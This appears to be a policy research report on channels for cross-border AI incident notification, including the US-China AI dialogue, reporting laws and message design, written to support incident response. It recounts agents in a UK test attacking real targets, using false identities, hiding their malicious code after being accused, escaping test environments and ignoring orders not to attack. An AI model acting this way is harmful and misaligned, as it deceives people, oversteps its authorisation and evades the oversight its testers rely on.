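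Leaders can make decisions that a duty officer can't, but a call between them is a political event. Accepting a call soon after an incident may look like forgiveness, and refusing one is an easy way to protest. Leaders are also few and busy, while a five-person desk can have someone awake at all times.

Technical contact is more likely to work when neither government is the suspect. The US-Russia working group focused on criminals. According to Khramov, Russia broke up the hacking group REvil while the working group was active, though no public evidence links that operation to a particular message. Even this cooperation ended when the wider relationship collapsed.

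### What secrecy hides

Governments classify most crisis communications, and nobody can rerun a crisis without the hotline to see what would have happened, as Ruhl points out. The public record is probably also biased towards failure, because both governments usually have good reason to keep quiet about a successful call. The Pentagon announced that China had declined the call in 2023, while the White House gave no details of how it told Moscow about the Kyiv trip. The success stories from the cybercrime networks have the opposite bias.

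The most important missing figure is the number of times the United States had occasion to call China. The public knows of three crises since 2001 in which China didn't answer or refused American calls. The failure rate was 30 per cent if there were ten occasions for a call in that time and 3 per cent if there were 100, and outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth.

The 2016 exchange with Russia is unusually well documented only because officials leaked parts of it and the Senate investigated. The leaks also did harm, because a government that expects its messages to reach the press will write them with that audience in mind. The Senate committee's public report omits the text of the first message. A Russian cybersecurity official later offered to publish the whole correspondence if Washington agreed, according to Fox Business' *Russian official offers to unveil correspondence with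 US*. Without the full correspondence, outsiders can't judge whether the first message was too vague to act on or whether Russia's answers were as exhaustive as Khramov claimed.

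## What a cross-border AI incident would demand of a channel

When an AI incident crosses a border, the people who can stop it usually work for a company. A judge can order a firm to keep its logs and a health ministry can trace patients, but the developer has to cut a customer off from a model, and the owner of a computer has to switch off what runs on it. An office that answers urgent messages about AI must therefore be able to reach those people at night. In July 2026 a British government institute stopped an American company's model within an hour of its own first alarm. The institute told the public a week later and published a full analysis after almost three months.

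### Four incidents that could need foreign help

The table sets out who could do what in four kinds of incident. The times are rough estimates.

| Incident | Who would probably notice first | Who holds the evidence | Who could stop the harm | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals a model's weights | The developer or its cloud provider | The same companies | The developer while copying is under way, then whoever hosts the copy | Minutes at first, possibly never once the copy is out |
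| An AI agent attacks systems abroad | The victim | The victim and whoever runs the agent | Whoever runs the agent, or the developer | Minutes to hours |
| Criminals misuse a foreign model | The developer or a victim | The developer and the victims | The developer, by closing the account | Minutes, until the criminals find another model |
| Several models share a dangerous flaw | An outside researcher or a testing institute | The finder and each developer | Each developer separately | Days to months |

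A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers without the developer's safeguards. If the file is one terabyte and the thief's connection carries one gigabit a second, copying takes a little over two hours. After that, the developer can do little alone. The copy may be running in a rented data centre in a third country. The data centre's owner has no duty to a foreign company but may have to obey its own government. A channel could help, but only if someone knows which data centre to look in.

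An AI agent is a model that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself. When an agent breaks into a computer system, the victim sees an intruder but often can't tell that it is an AI system, or whose. In another incident of July 2026, models that the American developer OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible, according to Cybersecurity News Digester. If the victim had been a power company in a rival country, that country's government might have suspected a military attack. A line on which it could ask "is this yours?" and get an honest answer within hours would then have been very useful.

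In cases of criminal misuse, the developer can see what the attacker typed and may notice before any victim does. Anthropic, another American developer, detected and disrupted a campaign in which a Chinese state-linked group used the company's coding tool to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries. But a developer can close accounts only on its own service. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that recent open models matched the cyber abilities of closed ones released four to seven months earlier, according to a summary on AISI's website. Anyone can download an open model, so a criminal who runs one at home has no account to close. The response then falls to the police and the hosting company, and the cybercrime networks routinely handle such cases.

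A shared flaw is the slowest to fix because several competing companies have to act. AISI has described an automated technique that bypasses the safeguards of even the best-defended systems. Each developer must test its models against such a technique and repair them. Nobody can recall open models that people have already downloaded.

Unlike a company, a government can compel a firm that refuses to help, and it can find out which firm is responsible when the victim doesn't know. But a ministry official who receives the first message at 3 a.m. will usually have to pass it on, as Norway's general police desk did when it rang a cybercrime specialist. The most important phone numbers are therefore those of the night staff at a few developers and cloud providers.

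### The July 2026 test

The best-documented case began as a routine exercise. AISI gave seven models a security challenge on a simulated network and ran it 122 times. It left internet access on so the agents could download tools, and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full abilities. Both choices were common practice in such tests, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (4 August 2026).

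In ten runs, agents took 19 actions that went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to win over the volunteer maintainer, who refused the code.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
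|---|---|
| 25–28 July | Agents act against real targets |
| Within those days | A member of the public points out the malicious code on the project's page |
| 28 July, morning | AISI's security monitoring flags unusual traffic, and AISI stops all runs within an hour |
| By 4 August | AISI tells GitHub, the American platform that hosts the project, and contacts other affected parties |
| 4 August | AISI publishes its report, and Anthropic and OpenAI respond |
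| 28 September | AISI reports similar conduct by a newer OpenAI model in simulations |
| About 1 October | AISI resumes most of its testing |
| 23 October | AISI and Anthropic publish separate analyses |

Someone outside AISI noticed the attack first. The agent reacted to the public accusation by changing its earlier submissions to look harmless, so the accusation must have come before AISI stopped the runs. The accuser had no way of knowing that a British government test was behind the code. In its account, AISI mentions no warning from that person or from GitHub, and credits its own general security monitoring with the discovery. A correct warning was therefore public while the only office that could have ended the attack knew nothing about it. The slowest part of the response was the time before anyone at AISI looked, as it was for the doctors in Wuhan.

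Several parties then needed to know about the incident. GitHub could remove what the agents had left behind, and it worked with AISI to warn the users the agents had contacted. The developers could examine their models. AISI's August report doesn't say when either developer was informed. On the day the report appeared, Anthropic was still looking forward to learning more about the incident from AISI, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

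The August report doesn't mention telling any other government either. GitHub and both developers are American, so the obvious recipient was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart. The two were publishing joint work that summer and may well have talked privately. AISI hasn't named the software project, so outsiders can't tell which country the maintainer lives in and which government had a reason to be informed. For its article *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*, The Record asked the Cabinet Office, which oversees AISI, whether anyone had contacted the police about possible computer misuse offences, but got no immediate answer.

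A channel between governments would most likely have helped other testers who were running the same models with internet access. A message sent on the evening of 28 July would have reached them a week before AISI's report. The benefit would probably have been smaller than a full week's warning, because on 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents from its own security tests, which gave careful testers much the same warning. The channel would not have stopped the agents any sooner, since AISI needed nobody's permission to switch off its own machines.

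### What the October reports add

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on the same day as AISI's analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The AISI researchers replayed the most serious run in a simulation. They took the model's summary of its work so far, added facts suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, although when asked separately it usually agreed that this would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section ordering it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

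The last result may overstate how disobedient the model is, because the order was in a summary and not in the user's instructions, where a model would normally receive one. Even so, a foreign government that asks for help with a runaway agent should ask someone to cut off the agent's access, because asking them to correct the agent is too unreliable.

The problem also affected more than one company's models. Six of the seven models in this experiment, from Anthropic and OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause harm. In September, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that OpenAI's next model took such actions more often than its two predecessors. What looked like one agent's misconduct in July had turned out to be a flaw shared by competing products, and a message about it would have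 concerned developers whose models were not in the original test.

Governments depend on developers for this kind of knowledge. AISI could run the models without filters only because the companies let it. Anthropic later paused some outside cyber tests and withheld its latest model from AISI's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

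### When should one government alert another?

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for an official to go through in order. An incident is classed as "escalate" if it needs international coordination, "alert" if other governments should know or could offer support, and "discard" if neither applies. The paper didn't assess the July case, so the right-hand column applies its criteria to AISI's account.

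| Criterion | Question | July 2026 case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did AI help to cause the incident? | Yes |
| 2 | Do existing rules exclude the field, as they may for military uses? | No |
| 3 | Did a model assist with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did someone steal weights, or did the developer lose control? | Arguable |
| 4 | Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? | Probably |
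| 5 | Has it caused severe or catastrophic harm? | No |
| 6 | Does containing it require international coordination? | Barely, as AISI dealt with GitHub directly |
| 7 | Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others? | No sign of it |
| 8 | Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere? | Yes |

The answer to criterion 8 makes the case an alert, which seems right because other governments had something to learn but did not need to act urgently.

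Criterion 3 could change the result, because any "yes" there means immediate escalation, even before anyone has confirmed harm. It is modelled on the health rules, under which a single case of smallpox must be reported whatever the circumstances. It is unclear whether Anthropic had lost control of Mythos 5. The model never broke out of its test environment and AISI could switch it off at will, which suggests Anthropic had not. But the model acted against strangers over several days while neither AISI nor, as far as is known, Anthropic was aware of it. Two sensible officials on night duty could disagree about whether to wake a minister.

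Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten other incidents and classified five as escalate, two as alert and three as discard. The incident most like the July case, in which an unidentified agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its code, was also classified as an alert. The exercise was useful practice, but it can't show how accurate the criteria are because there was no independent verdict to compare the results with. The researchers acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some cases differently.

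### Reporting laws and their deadlines

A government can pass on only what it knows, and for most AI incidents the developer knows first. Gomez and colleagues argue for compulsory reporting mainly because developers also have the least reason to report. Three sets of rules now require developers to report incidents or soon will.

| Rule | Usual deadline for a first report | Shorter deadline | Who receives it | Start date |
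|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | None in days | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | August 2025, with enforcement powers from August 2026 |
| EU code of practice, which developers sign voluntarily | 15 days, or 10 after a death | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as stolen weights; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The same | August 2025 |
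| California's SB 53 | 15 days | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour case | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | None | State authorities | January 2027 |

These deadlines suit a regulator checking whether a company is managing its risks, but they are too slow for most emergencies. A developer that discovered a theft of model weights on Monday morning could meet the code's five-day limit by reporting it on Saturday, long after a two-hour copy had finished.

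In most cases the duty to report also begins only after someone has been hurt. According to Gomez and colleagues, the EU Act's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights. In California, stolen weights count only if the theft leads to death, injury or damage to property. The code of practice is better here because it sets a separate deadline for cybersecurity breaches. California requires a report without confirmed harm only when a model deceives its own developer to escape control. In July the model deceived strangers, in a test run by a foreign government, and nobody was hurt. Anthropic would probably not have had to report this in California, and it is doubtful at best that the EU rules would have required a report.

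None of these rules requires anyone to inform a government outside the territory it covers. A report to the AI Office reaches a body that acts for all 27 EU countries, which is an advantage over 27 separate notices. California's law allows state officials to share reports with the federal government but does not mention foreign governments. So if an American model harmed people in Brazil, its developer could comply with every rule in the table without telling Brazil's government, which might learn of the harm from the news.

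### What the first message should contain

The first message has to be short enough to write within an hour and precise enough to act on. Cybercrime contact points already have a checklist for theirs. An AI version would need

- what the system did, to which computers, accounts or people, with times in local and universal time;
- the model, its version, who was running it, and which safeguards were on;
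- whether it is still active, and what the sender has done to stop it;
- what the sender wants, which may be nothing more than for the other side to know;
- what the sender doesn't yet know;
- which parts the recipient may pass on to possible victims;
- a name, a number to call back, and the time of the next update.

The fifth item deserves more attention than it usually gets. In Anthropic's first report on the three incidents of 30 July, the facts held up much better than the explanation. Anthropic wrote that its models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed these were part of a simulation, based on what the models had written in their reasoning. After further experiments, it concluded that the reasoning was biased, that the models had disregarded good evidence that they were on the real internet, and that it should not have made such strong claims so early.

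Accounts of the AISI test differ too. According to CTech, OpenAI said its model had used the internet in ways the instructions explicitly prohibited, but AISI wrote that it had not specifically told the agent to avoid the internet. Both accounts could be true if the instructions varied between runs or if AISI meant only Mythos 5. A recipient could settle this by reading the instructions, so the sender should attach them.

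By midday on 28 July, AISI could have written that an agent in a British test had submitted malicious code to a named project, that all runs had stopped, and that staff were checking the rest. It could not have given the total of 19 actions, which took days of review to establish, or said what the model understood about its situation, which researchers were still investigating in October. In August AISI had found no evidence of harm, and by October AISI (2026) stated that there had been none.

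No common format exists yet. NIST, the American standards agency, has said that it and CAISI plan to recommend how to respond when an AI system malfunctions or is misused. It would make sense to include a template in those recommendations.

### Keeping logs and pausing accounts

Preservation requests would suit AI incidents too, but the list of things to keep is longer. A developer should hold on to

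- the customer's instructions, and everything the model wrote and did;
- account, payment and connection records;
- the exact version of the model, with its settings.

The last of these has no equivalent in an ordinary cybercrime case. Järviniemi and colleagues learned most of what they know by rerunning the same model from the middle of the incident with small changes. Developers replace their models every few months, and one of Anthropic's incidents involved an early test version that was never released to the public. If the company deletes such a version, nobody can repeat the experiment.

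The request should also cover the model's full written reasoning. Anthropic uses a smaller model to summarise that reasoning, and at one point in the July test the summariser appeared to refuse to continue, according to The Record. Investigators with only the summary would have been missing part of the reasoning from when the model's conduct was worst.

A contact point in the Budapest network can already ask for a developer's logs like any other computer data, but the request must name an offence. A test that goes wrong may involve no crime, because nobody intended the result. An AI incident channel therefore needs a preservation request that doesn't depend on a criminal investigation.

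Keeping logs doesn't stop an agent that is still running, so the channel also needs a way to request a pause. The harm from a mistake varies widely with how much is shut off. Pausing one account for a day inconveniences one customer, though it may also alert a suspect whom the police are watching. Blocking a type of request for everyone affects people doing legitimate security work. Withdrawing a widely used model could disrupt hospitals and businesses in dozens of countries. A duty officer could reasonably pass on a request for a 24-hour pause of one account without asking anyone, but the company's leadership, and probably a minister, should decide whether to withdraw a model.

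### Objections

One objection is that governments can't report "AI incidents" without agreeing what they are. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, find agreement hardest on manipulation, psychological harm and loss of control, which lack accepted measures of severity. Some legal definitions also can't be applied quickly. A duty officer can't work out overnight whether a model has infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights".

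An urgent line doesn't need to cover everything. Gomez and colleagues class psychological harm among ChatGPT users as a case for escalation, based on OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 people a week show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The harm may be grave, but it continues from month to month, so a scheduled meeting would work as well as a call at night. The researchers suggest monitoring such harms against a baseline and reacting to unusual changes. Stolen weights and active attacks are much easier to define, and they are the incidents in which hours matter.

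False alarms are a more practical worry. After its first disclosures, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records of its models' work. Software flagged 9.2 million for closer review, which found the four incidents the company already knew about and nothing else as serious. That is 2.3 million flags for each incident. AISI has reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A channel that carried every such signal would soon be useless, so a person should check each one before it is sent, as staff at WHO's office for the Americas do with news reports.

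Checking need not take long. AISI went from an automatic alert to a confirmed incident within about an hour. Phrasing the message as a question also limits the damage if the suspicion is wrong, particularly between rivals, who will hear "your model is attacking us" as an accusation.

No threshold helps with incidents that nobody has found. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, but the company found it only in August, while collecting records for an outside reviewer. Its first search had missed the relevant files.

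Developers will also object that reports could expose trade secrets. A first message rarely needs to include any, because a victim doesn't need to know how a company trained its model. Protecting them is harder in the investigation that follows. AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the complete records of the July test, while a larger group saw versions with sensitive information removed. That arrangement worked between a company and a friendly government that already had access to the model. Anthropic seems unlikely to accept it with a Chinese ministry, or a Chinese developer with an American agency, so a channel between those two governments will probably have to rely on the facts in the messages.

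The strongest objection concerns flaws that others could exploit. A message explaining how to bypass the safeguards of five models could be used to attack them until all five developers have fixed the problem, and some governments would be tempted to use it. The long-standing practice in software security is to tell the maker first and everyone else once a repair is ready. AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have examined how far this approach suits AI safeguards. Between governments, the sender could describe the effect of a flaw and how to guard against it, and give the method only to the developers concerned. This does not work for open models, since people who have already downloaded one may never install the repair. For those, a government has to choose between warning other countries early, with some risk that the warning helps an attacker, and leaving them exposed to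 anyone who finds the same flaw independently.

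## AI incident channels agreed and proposed so far

China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, but by mid-November they had not said publicly who would answer it or what should prompt a message. Some researchers propose a small technical line between civilian agencies, a standing series of meetings or wider use of the existing hotlines. Others doubt that either government has an office able to use such a line well. Nearly all of this work concerns these two countries, so the government of Brazil or Indonesia would still have no reliable way to hear of an incident.

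### The September agreement

The US-China talks on AI began with President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry afterwards announced a dialogue on AI between the two governments, but the White House made no formal announcement, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York. It would cover incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Bessent kept export controls on AI chips out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

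President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September. Late that night the White House published a fact sheet containing a formal AI agreement, and China's State Council published its own text the next day. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the summit as having produced no such agreement, but it was written before the fact sheet appeared. The table compares the two governments' texts, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

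| Point | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agreed on their "establishment" |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

The two texts are almost identical on the channel itself. Both governments agreed "to establish" it but did not announce that it was working.

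"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, though the Chinese text keeps the ordinary word for AI. The difference is probably harmless among officials who know the background, but a duty officer could take "super intelligence" to mean only the most powerful systems. If criminals attacked a hospital with a free model several months behind the best ones, that officer might decide the channel didn't apply.

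Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) puts the AI channel seventh on China's list of outcomes. It reports in a separate paragraph that the two militaries want to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Listing the two separately suggests that the AI channel will be civilian, though neither government has confirmed this.

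### From Washington to Shenzhen

A week after the agreement, Bessent still described the notification process as something he planned to propose (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). Axios may have recorded the interview before the summit, or the presidents may have approved the idea and left the procedure for later, which would fit how little either side has published.

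Bessent also gave a reason why China might want the channel. He thought Chinese officials had not realised how powerful their own open models were, and said they changed their minds after Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to the American developer Anthropic. His talks with Vice Premier He Lifeng had covered uncontrolled AI agents and non-state groups using AI for cyber or biological attacks. Both countries face these threats, which makes them easier to discuss than their spying on each other.

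On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The channel would let either country promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

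This description is narrower than the September texts. Under it, each country would report trouble with its own models, much as a health ministry reports outbreaks on its own territory. It doesn't clearly cover a victim who finds an intruder and wants to ask whose it is. It also leaves open who should report a Chinese open model that a gang has altered and is running in a third country.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit of 18 and 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported in November that no written statement from the talks included this. Neither reported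 agreement establishes how an incident channel would work. The presidents are expected to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### What the two governments have made public

On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that public statements did not cover the channel's staffing, the threshold for an alert or what should follow one. The table shows the position on that date, based on the September texts and reports of Bessent's remarks.

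| Part of the channel | What officials had said | What was not public |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | "Serious" incidents | A definition or a threshold |
| Operators | Bessent and He discussed the proposal | The office at either end |
| Hours | Nothing | Whether anyone would be on duty at night |
| Reply times | Alerts should be prompt | Any limit for sending, acknowledging or answering a message |
| Confidentiality | Nothing | Whether the recipient could warn companies or other countries |
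| Tests | Nothing | Whether the two sides would run any, and who would see the results |
| Follow-up | Nothing | What each side should do after an alert |

The two governments may have settled some of this privately. They have good reason to keep the telephone numbers secret, but they could publish the operators' names, the hours and the test results without much risk. Officials announced guidelines for the 2015 cybercrime hotline within three months of the presidents' promise. The AI channel will reach the three-month mark in late December.

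### A narrow technical line

The most detailed design is in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, which Elmgren and Koh of IAPS, a research institute, published between the May and September summits. They provisionally recommend a voluntary line between civilian agencies for sharing technical facts, which would create no duty to do anything more. Staff would use it to exchange routine information between emergencies.

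Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. The definition excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse. It also excludes attacks that one side clearly attributes to the other's government, which they would leave to other channels.

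The case for such a modest line is mainly political. China has sought concessions in return for joining earlier arrangements with the United States, and a line that gives neither side an advantage offers little to bargain over. Elmgren and Koh think the best protection against such demands is for both governments to believe that they need the channel. They see signs of this belief in China's 2025 emergency plan, which puts AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and in the Trump administration's decision to strengthen its oversight of frontier models after Anthropic's limited release of Mythos.

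Elmgren and Koh suggest the State Department as the American host, with technical support from CAISI, the government centre that tests advanced models. The State Department already has experience running such a desk, because it operates the American end of the nuclear notification link. In China, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator. The Cyberspace Administration could instead lead, which would put the technical staff closer to the contact desk.

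Experience in the older networks supports their emphasis on routine use, but the limits on scope are harder to apply. When an unknown agent attacks a power company, the company can't tell at first whether a government sent it, so the duty officer wouldn't know whether the channel was the right one. If officers had to be sure before calling, they would lose the hours when a question could help most.

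The definition also leaves out near misses, such as the British test of July 2026. But Elmgren and Koh's design allows routine information sharing as well as urgent notification, so near misses could still be shared in ordinary messages.

### A standing dialogue

Godek and Elmgren would build the meetings first and develop the alert procedure within them. Their proposed AI Risk and Incident Dialogue adapts the regular military talks on encounters at sea. It would have four jobs:

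- agreeing on definitions of AI risks and incidents;
- sharing information about risks, incidents and each country's rules;
- setting up procedures for notification;
- reviewing incidents afterwards.

A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and company representatives, on both the military and civilian sides. The two governments would introduce it in phases.

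The main attraction is that the two sides can agree on definitions, which a telephone line alone doesn't provide. Before the talks, the technology analyst Paul Triolo expected them to try to agree on basics such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Reviews also matter because, after an incident, each side could explain what it had thought was happening, and the officers could correct the procedure before the next one. None of the US-China hotlines is publicly known to have had such a review.

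China could suspend such a dialogue, as it did the maritime talks in 2022. Elmgren, who contributed to both designs, and Koh suggest that notification could be set up "within or alongside" the dialogue. Setting it up alongside looks safer, because the alert line wouldn't depend on the meetings and duty officers could keep exchanging test messages during a suspension.

### Using the lines that already exist

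AI incidents may not require a new hotline. Ruhl argued in 2024 for either a dedicated AI hotline or an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on existing ones. His model is the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to communicate about nuclear accidents. They already had the 1963 hotline for urgent messages, so they needed that commitment more than they needed new equipment.

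An AI version could be quick to negotiate, and it would leave aside disputes such as chip exports. It could also include duties that a telephone line lacks. Ruhl suggests that each country might notify the other of major training runs, or before deploying new military AI systems. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in China's military, has similarly pointed to a 1972 agreement on incidents at sea as a model for managing the rivalry.

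In Ruhl's example, China learns that a third country's leading AI model is accumulating money on the stock markets and trying to enter systems linked to critical infrastructure. China calls the United States, and the two governments may have only minutes to act. A leader could get more done in that time than a technical officer who has to ask for permission.

The existing US-China lines are poorly suited to incidents that need a response within minutes, since the military link allows 48 hours or more to answer a request for a call. Elmgren and Koh add that the people who answer lack the expertise to judge what an AI incident means. China has also left American calls unanswered in several crises, including after the 1999 bombing of its embassy in Belgrade. Adding AI to the list of permitted subjects would not fix these problems.

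Reusing existing staff makes more sense than reusing existing telephone lines. The night staff at the State Department's nuclear desk could pass an AI message to a specialist. If a drone malfunctioned near a Chinese ship, the military link would still be the natural choice, because the officers at each end know about ships. Godek and Elmgren likewise want existing defence channels to handle military AI in the physical world.

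### Agencies that can act on a message

The Asia Society, an American research and cultural organisation, places the main problem inside the two governments. Its paper *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which the offices that understand advanced models have little power and the powerful offices can't evaluate the models. Political approval from the top then produces "a channel, not a process".

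CAISI has agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI, and has more of this expertise than any other American civilian office. The agreements are voluntary, and CAISI can't block or withdraw a model. Its position is also insecure. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head after four days because of his earlier work for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing evaluations. Bessent has influence with the president, but the Treasury is new to the subject and his staff is small.

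China has a different version of the problem. Its Cyberspace Administration approves generative AI services before release, so it has power over developers that CAISI lacks. But no Chinese agency specialises in evaluating the risks of frontier models. CnAISDA, which represents China among the world's AI safety institutes, is a network of existing organisations and does no testing itself, though some of its members do. The foreign ministry can speak for China abroad but can't direct the other ministries.

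The two most likely technical partners therefore differ in authority and expertise. If CAISI called the Cyberspace Administration about a dangerous Chinese model, the Chinese official could probably order the company to act but might not understand the warning. If the Cyberspace Administration called CAISI about an American model, the CAISI official would understand the warning but would have to ask the company to act voluntarily.

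The Asia Society expects the two governments to need at least one or two years to build a lasting arrangement. It hopes talks in the meantime will push both sides to organise themselves. But its analysis supports putting domestic work first, because a message is of little use to an office that can't judge or act on it. Elmgren and Koh accept that reporting systems are immature in both countries, but think waiting for them to mature could take too long.

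The cybercrime networks offer evidence for both positions. Contact points in countries without a preservation law were of some use because they could give advice and pass on questions, but foreign investigators could not rely on them to save logs. An AI line opened in 2027 and backed by weak agencies would probably have the same limits. Countries could use it to ask "is this yours?" long before they could use it to get an account paused.

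### Doubts about any channel

Specialists who have written about the AI channel question whether anyone will use it and whether the recipient will understand the message, but none appears to reject it outright.

Edelman, an American technology policy expert, told Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that the dialogue rests on "mutual interest" because the two governments don't trust each other on AI. He warned that the wider political relationship can hold back progress even on a useful subject. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, also thinks distrust could get in the way, and would start by sharing limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

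Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries have no shared criteria for giving notice and no common understanding of how to respond, so one might mistake a technical failure for an attack. A line could make this worse if a vague first message alarmed the recipient, who then had nobody to ask. This is a reason to agree on the contents of messages before the first emergency, but a weak reason for having no line, since a country that receives no message may also suspect an attack.

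China's aims are harder to judge. According to a commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, China has not publicly set out a clear agenda, which leaves the United States to shape many of the proposed topics. Bessent's list of subjects for the talks did not appear in China's public summary. If one government wants a warning system and the other mainly wants recognition as an equal, the second may attend the meetings but not answer calls.

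Trump's position is another uncertainty. The Straits Times reported that when he agreed to the channel in September, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. That view is compatible with a voluntary line but may conflict with a duty to report.

### Experts, leaders and companies

The only earlier round of official US–China AI talks took place in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the delegations mismatched, because the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The Asia Society instead describes both delegations as generalists without technical capacity or authority over frontier models, and gives this as the main reason the talks did not continue after the change of US president.

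Both accounts could be partly right, since officials from the White House and the State Department led the American experts. One meeting is weak evidence, and a new administration might have dropped its predecessor's talks no matter who had attended. The military hotline is a better test, because its Chinese staff reportedly lacked the authority to discuss anything sensitive. An AI specialist without authority would have the same problem, and a minister might not understand the question without a specialist's help.

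The best evidence supports having technical staff handle the first message, with written permission to confirm receipt, check facts and contact a developer. Leaders are needed for decisions with downsides, such as shutting down a popular model or admitting fault. The Cyberspace Administration may have an advantage in reaching them. The Asia Society expects the agency's warnings to reach the top quickly because Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, has a senior role on the party commission above it.

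Every design also needs a role for AI companies. Godek and Elmgren give them seats in the subgroups. Elmgren and Koh would reach American developers through CAISI, so that only governments use the international line. The second arrangement suits an emergency better, because a developer's employee on the line to Beijing might worry about trade secrets or legal liability, and the Asia Society warns of a perception in Beijing that American developers are increasingly part of the national security state. In a scheduled meeting, though, the same employee could help write the message template and explain which records the company keeps.

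### Two parties or many

Elmgren and Koh prefer a bilateral line between the United States and China because the two countries lead in frontier AI, and because more members would require more coordination and bring more competing agendas. They leave room for others to join later. A line between two countries is also easier to start, since it needs only two operators and one agreed procedure.

It becomes less practical as other countries want warnings too. If each of the other 191 UN member states wanted its own line to both Washington and Beijing, the number of lines would be:

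- 191 × 2 = 382 lines to the two leading countries;
- 1 line between those two;
- 383 lines in total.

A shared directory would need only 193 entries, one for each country. The two leading governments would each have to learn one procedure instead of 192.

An AI incident could require action by countries other than the US and China. A stolen model may be running in a data centre in Malaysia or the Gulf, where only the local government can order the owner to switch it off. Bessent's main worry about Chinese open models was that people can import them "anywhere in the world". Washington and Beijing can learn over a bilateral line that a model is running in a third country, but neither has the legal power to shut it down there.

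Several existing bodies could provide part of a wider network. None of them offers an emergency service for AI.

| Body | What it offers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| International network of AI institutes | Specialists who test models together | China was not a founding member, and the network was designed for research |
| OECD | A common format for describing AI incidents | Duty staff |
| UN cyber directory | Contacts in more than 120 countries, with ping tests | Expertise in AI |
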